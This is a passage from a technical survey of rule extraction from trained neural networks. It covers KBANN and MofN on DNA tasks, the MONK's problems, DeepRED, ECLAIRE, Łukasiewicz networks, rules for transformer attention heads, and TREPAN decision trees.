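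The splice-junction results were less favourable to the procedure of building a network from rules, training it and extracting new rules. SUBSET's rules did much worse than every other method, but C4.5, LINUS, MofN and the networks were statistically indistinguishable. C4.5, a decision-tree program, therefore did as well as the full procedure without using starting rules or a network.

### Fidelity where the network is wrong

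Towell and Shavlik also measured the rules' fidelity, and split the figures by whether the network itself was right:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | Agreement when the network was right | Agreement when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |

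These figures come from the training examples, which the network had already learned to fit, so they don't show how closely the rules match the network on new sequences. Equal accuracy on new sequences doesn't show that either.

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to use the rules to find a network's errors. On promoters, where there are only two possible answers, MofN's rules corrected 90% of the network's mistakes, so a person reading them would see almost no trace of those mistakes. But the 0.10 must come from very few cases, because overall agreement of 99% fits the other two figures, after rounding, only if the network made hardly any errors in training.

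For splice junctions, the three MofN figures imply that the network was wrong on about 3% of its 900 training examples, or about 28. The rules repeat about 9 of these mistakes and give a different answer on the other 19. They also differ from the network on about 44 of the 872 examples it got right. An auditor who used the rules' mistakes to find the network's would therefore collect at least 53 cases, only about 9 of which were also the network's mistakes, and would miss most of the network's errors.

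Comparing the rules' answers with the network's would work better. They disagree on about 63 examples, and the network is wrong on about 19 of those, or 30%, compared with 3% overall. If the same pattern held for new sequences, disagreement would be a useful warning sign, even though the rules alone don't reveal most of the errors.

### Reading the promoter rules

SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the starting sets and about as many antecedents, but Towell and Shavlik counted the rules before the final simplification, so the finished sets may contain more rules. On average, MofN's rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and had more negated antecedents.

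When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 promoter examples, MofN reduced its roughly 3,000 links to nine rules. One of these rules recognises a minus-10 site from three positions, which lie 12, 11 and 7 nucleotides before the starting point. At least two of these conditions must hold:

- position 12 is C;
- position 11 is A;
- position 7 is T.

In addition, position 12 must not be A or G, position 11 must not be C, G or T, and position 7 must not be C or G.

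Much of the rule's selectivity comes from its prohibitions. Position 11 must be A, because the rule excludes the other three letters. That A meets one of the two required conditions, so the sequence also needs either a C at position 12 or a T at position 7. Only three combinations pass at positions 12, 11 and 7, in that order: C-A-A, C-A-T and T-A-T. The closest starting rule accepted only T-A-T, while the extracted rule also allows a C at position 12.

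Other rules still contain weights. In one, four letters of a minus-10 pattern (T, A, T and a later T) count 3.0 each, a G and an A in the gap before the last T count 1.8 each, and the total must exceed 10. A sequence satisfies this rule if it has all four heavier letters, which total 12, or three of them and at least one lighter letter, which total at least 10.8. Two heavier letters are not enough, because even with both lighter ones they total only 9.6. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky" and were not fully satisfied with them, although they noted that biologists already used a similar format, the weight matrix.

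None of the nine rules includes conformation, so a sequence with both contact sites counts as a promoter regardless of the rest of the sequence. EITHER also deleted the conformation rules and LINUS seldom used them, so their disappearance is not specific to MofN. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two contact sites matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests. Ortega writes in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* that a domain expert also supported dropping those rules.

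This is a good use of readable rules, since a biologist could not have seen the same thing in 3,000 weights. But the evidence comes from only 53 promoters. The rules' apparent confirmation of the contact sites is even weaker evidence, because the researchers who compiled those promoters also wrote one of the sources for the starting rules.

### Why extracted rules can beat their network

In their first experiments, Towell and Shavlik found that MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on new sequences than the networks they came from, on both DNA problems. This seems odd, because extraction only removes and averages weights and adds no information about DNA. A network can also represent every M-of-N rule, so the rules are no more expressive.

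They attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. In a network built from rules, many of these patterns end up in the light links. MofN removes most of these links, much as researchers prune networks to make them more accurate on new data.

The best evidence from the DNA problems comes from a change Towell and Shavlik made to the training procedure to reduce overfitting. The networks became more accurate, the extracted rules stayed about the same, and the difference between them was no longer significant. Accuracy also fell less from training to test examples for MofN's rules than for the networks. This is weak evidence by itself, because SUBSET's rules also had a small gap, and they were less accurate on the training examples than MofN's rules were on new ones.

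The size of the effect probably depends on how long training continues. In a separate check for their 1994 paper, Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy on new examples after every pass through the training data. Accuracy often peaked before training ended, but they never found a significant or consistent decline afterwards. The stopping rules differed from those in the extraction experiments, so this result does not contradict the explanation. But it gives no reason to expect extracted rules to routinely beat a well-trained network.

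### The MONK's problems

Nobody knew the correct rules for the DNA problems, so Towell and Shavlik couldn't check whether MofN had found them. To do that, they used the MONK's problems, artificial tasks with known rules on which Thrun and others had compared 25 learning programs in 1991. The cases are 432 imaginary characters, one for each combination of six features such as head shape, jacket colour and whether the character wears a tie.

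In one problem, a character is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the other, harder problem, a character is a monk if exactly two of six conditions hold: round head, round body, smiling, holding a sword, red jacket and wearing a tie. Expressing this with ordinary if-then rules takes 15 rules of six antecedents each, one for every pair of conditions. A single M-of-N rule is enough, requiring at least two of the six conditions but not three or more. The programs in the 1991 comparison averaged 88.8% on the easier problem and 76.3% on the harder one. In the harder problem, 142 characters are monks, so answering "no" every time would score 67.1%.

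Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, built a network from the damaged version, and measured how many training examples the network needed to recover. They damaged the rules by adding antecedents, deleting them, or swapping correct ones for irrelevant ones. In the easier problem they also negated some antecedents, and in the harder one they changed how many antecedents had to be true. This gave 5 damaged versions of the rules for the easier problem and 15 for the harder one.

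For each version, they trained the network on a small share of the characters, extracted rules with MofN and SUBSET, and tested the network and both rule sets on all 432. If any of the three made a mistake, they started again with a fresh copy of the network and a slightly larger training set. They averaged the results over 25 repetitions.

MofN did very well when the network could learn its training examples. In all but one case, its rules classified every character correctly after fewer examples than the network needed. It extracted exactly the original rules in four of the five versions of the easier problem, and added several useless antecedents in the fifth. In the harder problem, it extracted the correct rules every time it learned the task. SUBSET was erratic. It once needed fewer examples than MofN, but in another case it never found the easier problem's rules, although the network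 reliably learned them from half of the characters.

These results also support the overfitting explanation more directly than the DNA experiments do. Whenever MofN's rules were perfect and the network was not, the network had classified all its training examples correctly. Its errors on the remaining characters came from chance patterns in the light links, which MofN had removed.

In 7 of the 15 altered versions of the harder problem, the network could not learn even its training examples. Swapping a single required antecedent for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this, as was requiring exactly four or five conditions, or accepting any number at or above some minimum. Towell and Shavlik left these seven versions out of their averages, so the favourable comparison covers 13 of the 20 versions.

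They had expected a network with bad starting rules to behave like an ordinary one. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the harder problem from 47% of the characters, and the easier one from 39%. The seven failing networks, which started with slightly wrong rules, instead got stuck at local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, and did worse than networks given no rules. MofN and SUBSET rarely recovered the correct rules from these seven networks.

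### How much the starting rules contributed

The promoter result looks like a large achievement for the network, which began with rules that recognised nothing. Ortega showed how little had to change. Ortega removed the conformation rules, kept the contact patterns as they were, and let a sequence miss a fixed number of letters in each pattern. This involves no training:

| Letters a sequence may miss in each pattern | Promoters missed (of 53) | False alarms (of 53) | Accuracy |
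|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

The 93.4% somewhat overstates accuracy because it comes from the best of several settings, compared using all the data. But when Ortega chose the setting using only 10 training examples, accuracy on other sequences still averaged 88.7%, and with 85 training examples it was 92.5%. The starting rules named nearly all the right letters. Their main fault was requiring all of them to match, which M-of-N rules are well suited to fixing.

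Much of MofN's lead over EITHER and C4.5 may therefore come from the form of its rules, a possibility Towell and Shavlik considered. RNA polymerase can bond to DNA at several points, and a promoter works if enough of those bonds form, which resembles an M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik's other hypothesis was that MofN does better because network training allows finer adjustment.

Baffes and Mooney (1993), in *Symbolic Revision of Theories with M-of-N Rules*, rebuilt EITHER so that it could also change the number of conditions a rule requires. The new program, NEITHER-MofN, uses no neural network, yet it was about as accurate as KBANN on promoters and ran more than ten times faster than ordinary network training. Its revised rule set was slightly smaller than the starting set. The comparison with KBANN is loose because the two groups used different subsets of the data. Donoho and Rendell, in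 *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories*, conclude from the similar results that KBANN's strength lies in changing the representation, and that many problems may not need a neural network to do this.

That seems the most plausible interpretation for promoters. It weakens the case for training a network just to obtain better rules, but extraction is still useful to someone who already has a trained network and needs to understand it.

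The value of starting rules also depends on the amount of training data. With small training sets, Towell and Shavlik found KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both DNA problems. With the largest training sets, its lead on promoters shrank to about 4 points, and on splice junctions it fell about 2 points behind. They attribute the splice-junction result to sparse starting rules, which supplied few useful intermediate concepts. They also suggest that starting rules may keep a network close to the solution the rules describe, even when there is enough data to find a better one.

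The experiments show that MofN can produce short and accurate rules from a small network if the network was built from nearly correct rules and the task involves counting evidence. They are poor evidence about other cases, because both DNA problems involve sequences and began with rules that were too strict, a fault that KBANN handles slightly better than other faults. *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) accepts that the advantage over purely symbolic methods "may well be problem-specific", but argues that adjusting a network's weights is a better way to search on real problems than editing rules. Researchers also applied KBANN to other tasks, including protein folding and the control of a simple chemical plant. However, *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (Mooney and Shavlik, 2021) concedes that the research on refining rules never had the lasting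 impact of some other work of its time.

Shavlik reports that Nowlan and Hinton's clustering technique improved MofN's results on ordinary networks when Craven and Shavlik tried it in 1993. However, the technique has to be used during training, so it doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

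## Rules for deep networks

MofN and other methods of its time worked on small networks. *NN2Rules* (2022) notes that later weight-based methods usually assumed a single hidden layer of units with the logistic response. Deep networks have many hidden layers, and their units, unlike KBANN's, are not assigned meanings in advance. Many also use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and otherwise output the sum itself. Because a ReLU's output has no upper limit, describing the unit as "on" loses most of the information it carries.

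### Exact rules, one region at a time

In a ReLU network, the inputs that activate the same set of units form a region. Within each region the network is linear, and its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because only multiplication and addition remain once the active units are fixed.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

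and assigns an input to class 1 when f exceeds 0.5. Both units depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂, which leaves three regions:

| Region | First unit | Second unit | f | Class 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0 < s ≤ 1 | s | 0 | s | s > 0.5 |
| s > 1 | s | s − 1 | s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s | s < 1.5 |

The fourth combination, with only the second unit active, would need s to be at most 0 and above 1 at once. Joining the last two rows of the table gives the exact rule for class 1:

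$$0.5 < x_1 + x_2 < 1.5$$

If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the rule means that exactly one of them is 1, a function known as XOR ("exclusive or").

M-of-N extraction assumes that each unit is either on or off, which would give a wrong rule here. When s is 1.2, both units are active, and counting each as 1 gives f = 1 − 2 = −1, which is not class 1. The units actually output 1.2 and 0.2, so f = 1.2 − 2(0.2) = 0.8, and the input belongs to class 1.

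The same procedure works for any ReLU network. Each region gives one rule, whose antecedents state which units are active and that the region's formula exceeds the cutoff. The number of regions is the main difficulty. A network with T hidden units can have at most 2ᵀ of them, one for each combination of active and inactive units. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) showed that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. With two inputs and 24 hidden units in one layer, the maximum is 301 regions, the most pieces that 24 straight lines can cut a plane into. A formula in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) implies that the same 24 units in three layers of eight can produce more than 9,000 regions.

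These are maximums, but a particular network may have far fewer regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with six hidden units in which only 7 of the 64 conceivable combinations of active and inactive units occur, and the function has just 3 linear pieces. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can count a network's regions exactly, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is intractable in the worst case. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported exact counts for trained digit-recognition networks, but these had only 22 hidden units.

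Even a short list of exact rules could be unreadable. In the example, each antecedent is a condition on x₁ + x₂. In a network whose inputs are 784-pixel images, an antecedent can be a condition on a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, and a rule may need one such condition for every hidden unit. Extraction methods for deep networks have therefore used approximate rules, so that each antecedent can test a single input.

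### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, knew of no earlier algorithm that anyone had tested on deep networks. Their method extends CRED, a 2001 algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, and works backwards from the output:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the output of every unit.
2. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer, and convert it into rules.
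3. Treat each condition in those rules as a new yes-or-no question, and grow a tree that answers it from the layer before.
4. Repeat until the conditions are about the inputs.
5. Substitute the rules into one another, deleting contradictions and redundant conditions.

For the small network above, step 2 could find the rule "class 1 if the first unit exceeds 0.5 and the second is below 0.5", which is exactly right. Step 3 then expresses each condition in terms of x₁ and x₂. The boundary of each condition is a slanted line, which each tree approximates with a staircase.

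DeepRED counts as weight-based extraction because it examines the network's internals, but it trains its decision trees on recorded outputs and never uses the weights. Its rules may not hold for inputs unlike the training examples.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks and compared it with a decision tree trained only on the networks' answers. They stopped any run that needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Of 141 runs, 65 exceeded one of these limits, mostly because the rules multiplied during merging. On a network that distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, only 4 of 21 runs finished, all of them after the researchers had removed unimportant pixels.

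Whether DeepRED or the plain tree did better depended on the problem. On an artificial problem that involved comparing inputs with one another, which trees express badly, DeepRED's best rules were more faithful and much shorter than the plain tree's. The plain tree did much better on a similar problem that suited trees. More training data didn't reliably help DeepRED and often lowered its fidelity.

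DeepRED's clearest success was on a hand-built network that computed XOR for eight inputs, outputting "yes" when an odd number of them were 1. The plain decision tree never did better than chance, because it would need all 256 possible inputs as examples. DeepRED matched the network perfectly with 150. It needed fewer because the network combines its inputs in pairs, so the examples only have to cover the combinations within each pair at each layer. For a four-input version, the four examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 would be enough.

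The perfect rule set had 128 rules of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. It is equivalent to "an odd number of inputs are 1", but DeepRED's rules cannot include conditions on counts. An M-of-N style rule could have expressed it as "exactly 1, 3, 5 or 7 of the 8 inputs are 1".

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, traced DeepRED's excessive growth to its substitution of one condition at a time. If each of the two conditions in the small example becomes a staircase of 10 rules, merging them can produce 100 combinations, and every further layer multiplies the number again. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, replaces whole rules instead. It labels each training example by whether the complete rule applies, then learns rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. It does this separately for every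 hidden layer and pools the resulting rules, which vote on each case. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and roughly with the cube of the number of examples.

They compared ECLAIRE with an updated DeepRED and with a query-based tree learner that saw only the network's answers. The table gives fidelity and the number of rules, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation:

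| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Query-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53.0%, 1 rule |
| Breast cancer, staining subtype | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
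| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
| Recognising 26 letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

ECLAIRE was at least as faithful as DeepRED on every task, usually with far fewer rules. On the cancer and particle tasks, ECLAIRE, which looks inside the network, was at most 2 percentage points more faithful than the query-based method and needed roughly two to ten times as many rules. On letters, it was less faithful than the query-based method until the researchers let it use the raw inputs as an extra layer. That raised its fidelity to 64.7% with 1,842 rules, which still disagreed with the network on about a third of cases.

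XOR is again the exception. A tree tests one input at a time, and neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the answer by itself, so the query-based learner found no useful first test and gave every case the same label. ECLAIRE could use the hidden layers, which had already combined the two inputs. Using the hidden layers therefore seems worthwhile mainly when they combine inputs in a way that a tree would miss.

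In the tissue-type row, one type makes up 91.3% of the cases, so always naming it would be more accurate than using ECLAIRE's rules, which were right 88.9% of the time. But the rules separated the two types better than a constant answer could.

All these networks were tiny by current standards, and the largest had five hidden layers with 248 units in total. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) concludes that explaining a whole deep network in this way seems impractical, since every feature needs a hierarchy of rules beneath it. Some layers in its experiments did have highly explainable rules, which suggests extracting rules from only parts of a network.

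### Training a network to be a formula

Another option is to change the network so that it is easier to read. *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, from DeepRED's research group, describes retraining a network towards fewer links and units that are clearly on or off. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains networks whose units are themselves logical operations, so they can be read without approximation.

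In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). When x and y can only be 0 or 1, these are the ordinary Boolean operations. A unit in Leandro's networks has the same mathematical form as these operations because it adds a constant b to its weighted sum and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

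The condition for reading a unit exactly is that every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and that b has one of two values. If p of the weights are 1 and n are −1, then

- b = 1 − p makes the unit an "and" of its inputs;
- b = n makes it an "or".

An input with a weight of −1 appears negated, and one with a weight of 0 is left out. For example, a unit with b = −1 and weights of 1 on "steady job" and "low debt" computes "steady job and low debt".

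The condition excludes some units that are easy to describe in other ways. Give three inputs a weight of 1 each and set b to −1, and for inputs of 0 or 1 the unit computes "at least 2 of 3", the rule that KBANN's "affordable" unit learned in the earlier example. But an "and" would need b = −2 and an "or" would need b = 0. Leandro's procedure then tries splitting the unit into a chain of two-input units and keeps the closest match, measured by

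$$\lambda = e^{-\text{(mean absolute error)}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The candidates here include "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" and "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃". Each is wrong for one of the eight possible inputs, so the mean error is 0.125 and λ is 0.88. The extracted formula would contain one of them, although the network computes neither.

A second measure tracks whether training has pushed the weights to whole numbers:

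$$\Delta(N) = \sum_k (w_k - \text{nearest integer to } w_k)^2$$

Leandro counts a network as "crystallized" when Δ is below 0.001. A weight of 0.98 adds 0.0004 to Δ, so three such weights exceed the limit. A small Δ doesn't guarantee that a network is readable, because b may still have the wrong value, as in the 2-of-3 unit. It also doesn't guarantee that the formula is accurate.

To build deeper networks, Leandro uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that merges the two always has two weights of 1, so it is automatically an "and" when b is −1 and an "or" when b is 0. The layers between these merging units have no such guarantee and still have to meet the condition through training.

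Leandro compared three training methods on six small datasets, with ten runs each. The first combines residual connections with Levenberg–Marquardt, a fast optimisation method, and leaves the weights free to settle on whole numbers. With this method, all ten runs crystallized on one dataset and none on another. The second method rounds the weights at every step, and the third adds a penalty that pulls them towards −1, 0 and 1. Networks trained with either of these always crystallized, but their units generally needed the approximate splitting procedure.

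Accuracy was poor. Two of the datasets are the MONK's problems on which Towell and Shavlik tested MofN. The best of the three methods averaged 60.0% on the easier one and 70.4% on the harder one, both below the averages from the 1991 comparison. Across all the experiments, Leandro reports only one formula that met the condition throughout. It came from a third MONK's problem, took six training steps and was 97.2% accurate:

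$$F = \neg(\text{body shape} \oplus \text{jacket colour})$$

where ⊕ is "or" and ¬ is "not". Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to wrong labels that the problem's designers added on purpose. That is doubtful, because they added them only to the training examples. If the two inputs stand for an octagonal body and a blue jacket, a better explanation is that the formula is incomplete. The designers' rule also accepts characters with a green jacket and a sword, whatever their body shape. Exactly 12 of the 432 characters qualify only in this way, which is 2.8%. The formula was an exact account of the network and still missed part of the true rule.

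Leandro also presents a formula for diagnosing heart disease that uses 5 of 22 inputs and was 85% accurate on test patients. It predicts disease when neither of two low-risk patterns holds, one of which is normal blood pressure, a normal exercise reading and no blocked vessels. However, the paper's main results list 60.0% accuracy for this training method in all ten runs, so the formula cannot be typical of those runs. The formula also uses "and" in an unusual sense. Three conditions that each hold to degree 0.6 combine to max(0, 1.8 − 2) = 0, so a patient who moderately fits all three parts of a pattern doesn't fit the pattern at all.

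### Rules from transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Their distinctive component is the attention head, which determines how much information each token takes from the tokens before it. Large models have hundreds of heads or more, and researchers have so far extracted rules only for individual parts of these models.

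Some image transformers can also be trained for readability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which penalises a transformer for using many units at once, converts their outputs to zeros and ones, and learns rules from the result. One rule classifies a picture as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. By itself, this rule would also classify a forest as a bathroom. It makes sense only in an ordered list, after earlier rules have classified other pictures.

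*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from GPT-2 small, an existing language model, without changing it. Single units in such models rarely have a clear meaning, so the paper uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's numbers as a combination of a few active "features". The rules describe which input features activate an attention head's output features. In the first layer, the input features correspond to particular tokens, so the rules are about words, but in later layers the rules are about features that themselves need explaining.

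The basic kind of rule is the skip-gram, which applies when one token appears somewhere before another. The researchers calculated two scores from the model's weights. One measures how strongly the later token makes the attention head attend to the earlier one, and the other measures how much the earlier token then raises the output feature's activation. For one feature in the first layer, the top-scoring pair was "If" followed by "then", which accounted for most of the feature's activation.

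Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head and found that around 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of the features well. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all, with no borderline cases. Even so, the rules did worse and needed more terms in later layers.

They also found behaviour that skip-gram rules can't express. One feature becomes active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it by drawing the head's attention away. Such absence rules, which require a word to be missing, affect at least a quarter of the features, and more than half by one of the paper's own counts. They are easy to miss when studying only the texts that activate a feature, because the suppressing word seldom appears there. To check the effect,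 the researchers inserted suppressing words into texts, and the features' activity fell further with each copy. Other features respond to how often a word such as "games" occurs, which is closer to an M-of-N rule.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention heads with short Python programs instead. They recorded where each head directed its attention in simple stories, showed a summary to another language model, and asked it to write a program that predicts the same pattern from the text alone. The programs can refer to word positions and grammar. The method is closer to query-based extraction applied to one component, because it never reads the head's weights. Running it on 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

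Each program's score is its overlap with the attention head, calculated by adding up the smaller of their two weights on each token and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, a program that gives everything to the first token scores 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. Using the best program for each head from the model's whole collection, the average was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though the appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama. When each head was matched with the program written for it, the average was only 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, so the best program for a head was almost always written for a different head.

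In a stricter test, Hayes and colleagues replaced the models' heads with the programs, in order of overlap. The models lost little accuracy on six question-answering tests until 30–40% of heads had been replaced. But many of these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little, and deleting them worked about as well for the first half of the heads in GPT-2 and the first third in TinyLlama. The programs showed a clearer benefit in predicting text, where replacing heads did less damage than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. The programs replace only a head's attention pattern, so they don't explain the learned weights that determine what the head does with the information it collects.

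*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) studies the layers between the attention heads in models with up to 7 billion parameters. It looks for single channels (individual numbers in a layer's output) that change the model's answer when fixed at their average value. For each one, it extracts a rule that predicts which questions the channel affects. In arithmetic, the rules use properties such as whether the first number is divisible by 3 or whether the result lies between 175 and 200.

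Disabling all of the channels together turned at least 97.6% of the models' correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones. Across arithmetic and one other type of task, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 such channels. For 399 of them (23%), they had a rule whose predictions on new cases had a correlation of at least 0.70 with the real effects. They showed that the other 1,350 also influence answers, but had no rule that reliably predicts when.

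## Learning a decision tree by questioning the model

Some early extraction methods treated the network as a closed box but still had to search for rules. They tested candidates such as "approve if the applicant has a steady job and no past default" against the network one at a time. With n yes-or-no features there are 3ⁿ such rules, because a rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. For 20 features that is about 3.5 billion.

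Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, replaced the search with learning. Programs that learn rules from labelled examples already existed, and a trained network can label any input, so extraction becomes an ordinary learning task. The difference is that the program learns how the network behaves rather than the truth about loans or patients. This is easier in one respect than learning from data, because a bank has a fixed number of past applicants but can invent as many new ones as it likes. It can run the network on them and concentrate on the kinds of applicant for which the rules are still poor.

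Their 1994 algorithm learned both plain if-then rules and M-of-N rules, and in their experiments it was more efficient than search-based extraction. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why a different algorithm replaced it. The 1994 version checked whole regions at once, for example whether the network approves every applicant with a steady job and no past default. This is easy for a network without hidden units. A network with hidden units requires something like Thrun's interval method, which may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary. Separate rules also leave some inputs uncovered, and these become harder to find as the list of rules grows. A decision tree covers every input because each one ends at some leaf.

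### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN, the replacement, only needs the network's answers to individual inputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their true labels with the network's answers.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. Pick the leaf where a further test could do most to improve fidelity.
4. If too few training examples reach that leaf, generate more inputs that would reach it and label them with the network.
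5. Find the M-of-N test that best separates the network's classes at that leaf.
6. Create a new leaf for each outcome, and close any leaf where the network almost always gives the same answer.
7. Go back to step 3 until every leaf is closed or the tree reaches its size limit.

Because of the first step, the tree also learns the network's mistakes. If the network declines an applicant who repaid an earlier loan, that applicant is labeled "decline" in the tree's training examples.

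All tree-growing programs have fewer examples for choosing the lower tests in a tree, and generated inputs solve this problem. Each test divides the examples among its branches, so a program that starts with 300 patients may have only a few dozen left on a branch after three tests. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik made TREPAN consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing any test. If 30 training examples reach a leaf, it generates the other 970.

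TREPAN generates an applicant by drawing a value for each feature from the values in the training data, subject to the tests higher up the tree. If 70% of past applicants had a steady job, about 70% of the invented ones will too, unless an earlier test has already determined whether they have one. It draws the features separately, so it can produce combinations that no real applicant would have.

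The order of growth in step 3 depends on a score for each leaf n:

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree matches the network. Suppose 40% of applicants reach one leaf and the tree matches the network on 90% of them. The leaf's score is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04. A second leaf receives only 10% of applicants, but its fidelity is 55%, so its score is 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045. TREPAN splits the second leaf first because it accounts for slightly more of the total disagreement.

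Trying every possible M-of-N test would take far too long, so step 5 starts with the best single condition and builds on it. At each step, TREPAN can add a condition and either keep M the same or raise it by one. It keeps a change only if the new test separates the classes better. For example, it can start with "steady job", add "low debt" and raise M to get 2 of {steady job, low debt}, then add "owns a home" and keep M the same to get 2 of {steady job, low debt, owns a home}. This is the rule that the "affordable" unit learned in the KBANN example, and a tree limited to one condition per test would need five tests to express it. TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path, because finding an input that satisfies several overlapping tests can be hard.

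TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when the network very probably gives the same answer for at least 95% of the inputs reaching it. In these experiments, the tree was limited to 15 tests. Craven and Shavlik included the size limit because some networks need a very large tree to describe them faithfully, and a user may prefer a smaller, less exact one.

### Results on four tasks

The first task was diagnosing heart disease from 13 features in 303 patients. The second was recognising promoters in a set of 468 sequences, which was larger and more complex than Towell and Shavlik's. The third was finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins, with 20,000 examples, and the fourth was predicting the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes. Each network had at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units.

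Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those from two programs that learn directly from the data. One was C4.5, and the other was ID2-of-3, which also uses M-of-N tests. All the figures below are for cases held back from training:

| Task | C4.5's accuracy | ID2-of-3's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
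| Promoters | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both rivals on every task, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. MofN's success on DNA may have come largely from the form of its rules. The comparison with ID2-of-3 is more informative because ID2-of-3 can use that same form. Craven later reran the comparison with different settings and gave ID2-of-3 most of TREPAN's refinements. ID2-of-3 was still less accurate on heart disease (76.2% against 83.2%), but it was more accurate on a new task, predicting which letters in English words carry stress.

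On the heart disease data, TREPAN's tree was 2.7 points less accurate than the network, while C4.5 was 13.5 points less accurate. There are only two possible diagnoses, so whenever TREPAN's tree and the network disagreed, one of them was right. They disagreed on 5.9% of patients, so given the 2.7-point gap, only the network must have been right on about 4.3% of patients and only the tree on about 1.6%. The network misdiagnosed about 47 of the 303 patients. The tree repeated about 42 of those errors, so studying it could reveal a good deal about where the network goes wrong. It also corrected about 5 of the network's errors and added about 13 of its own.

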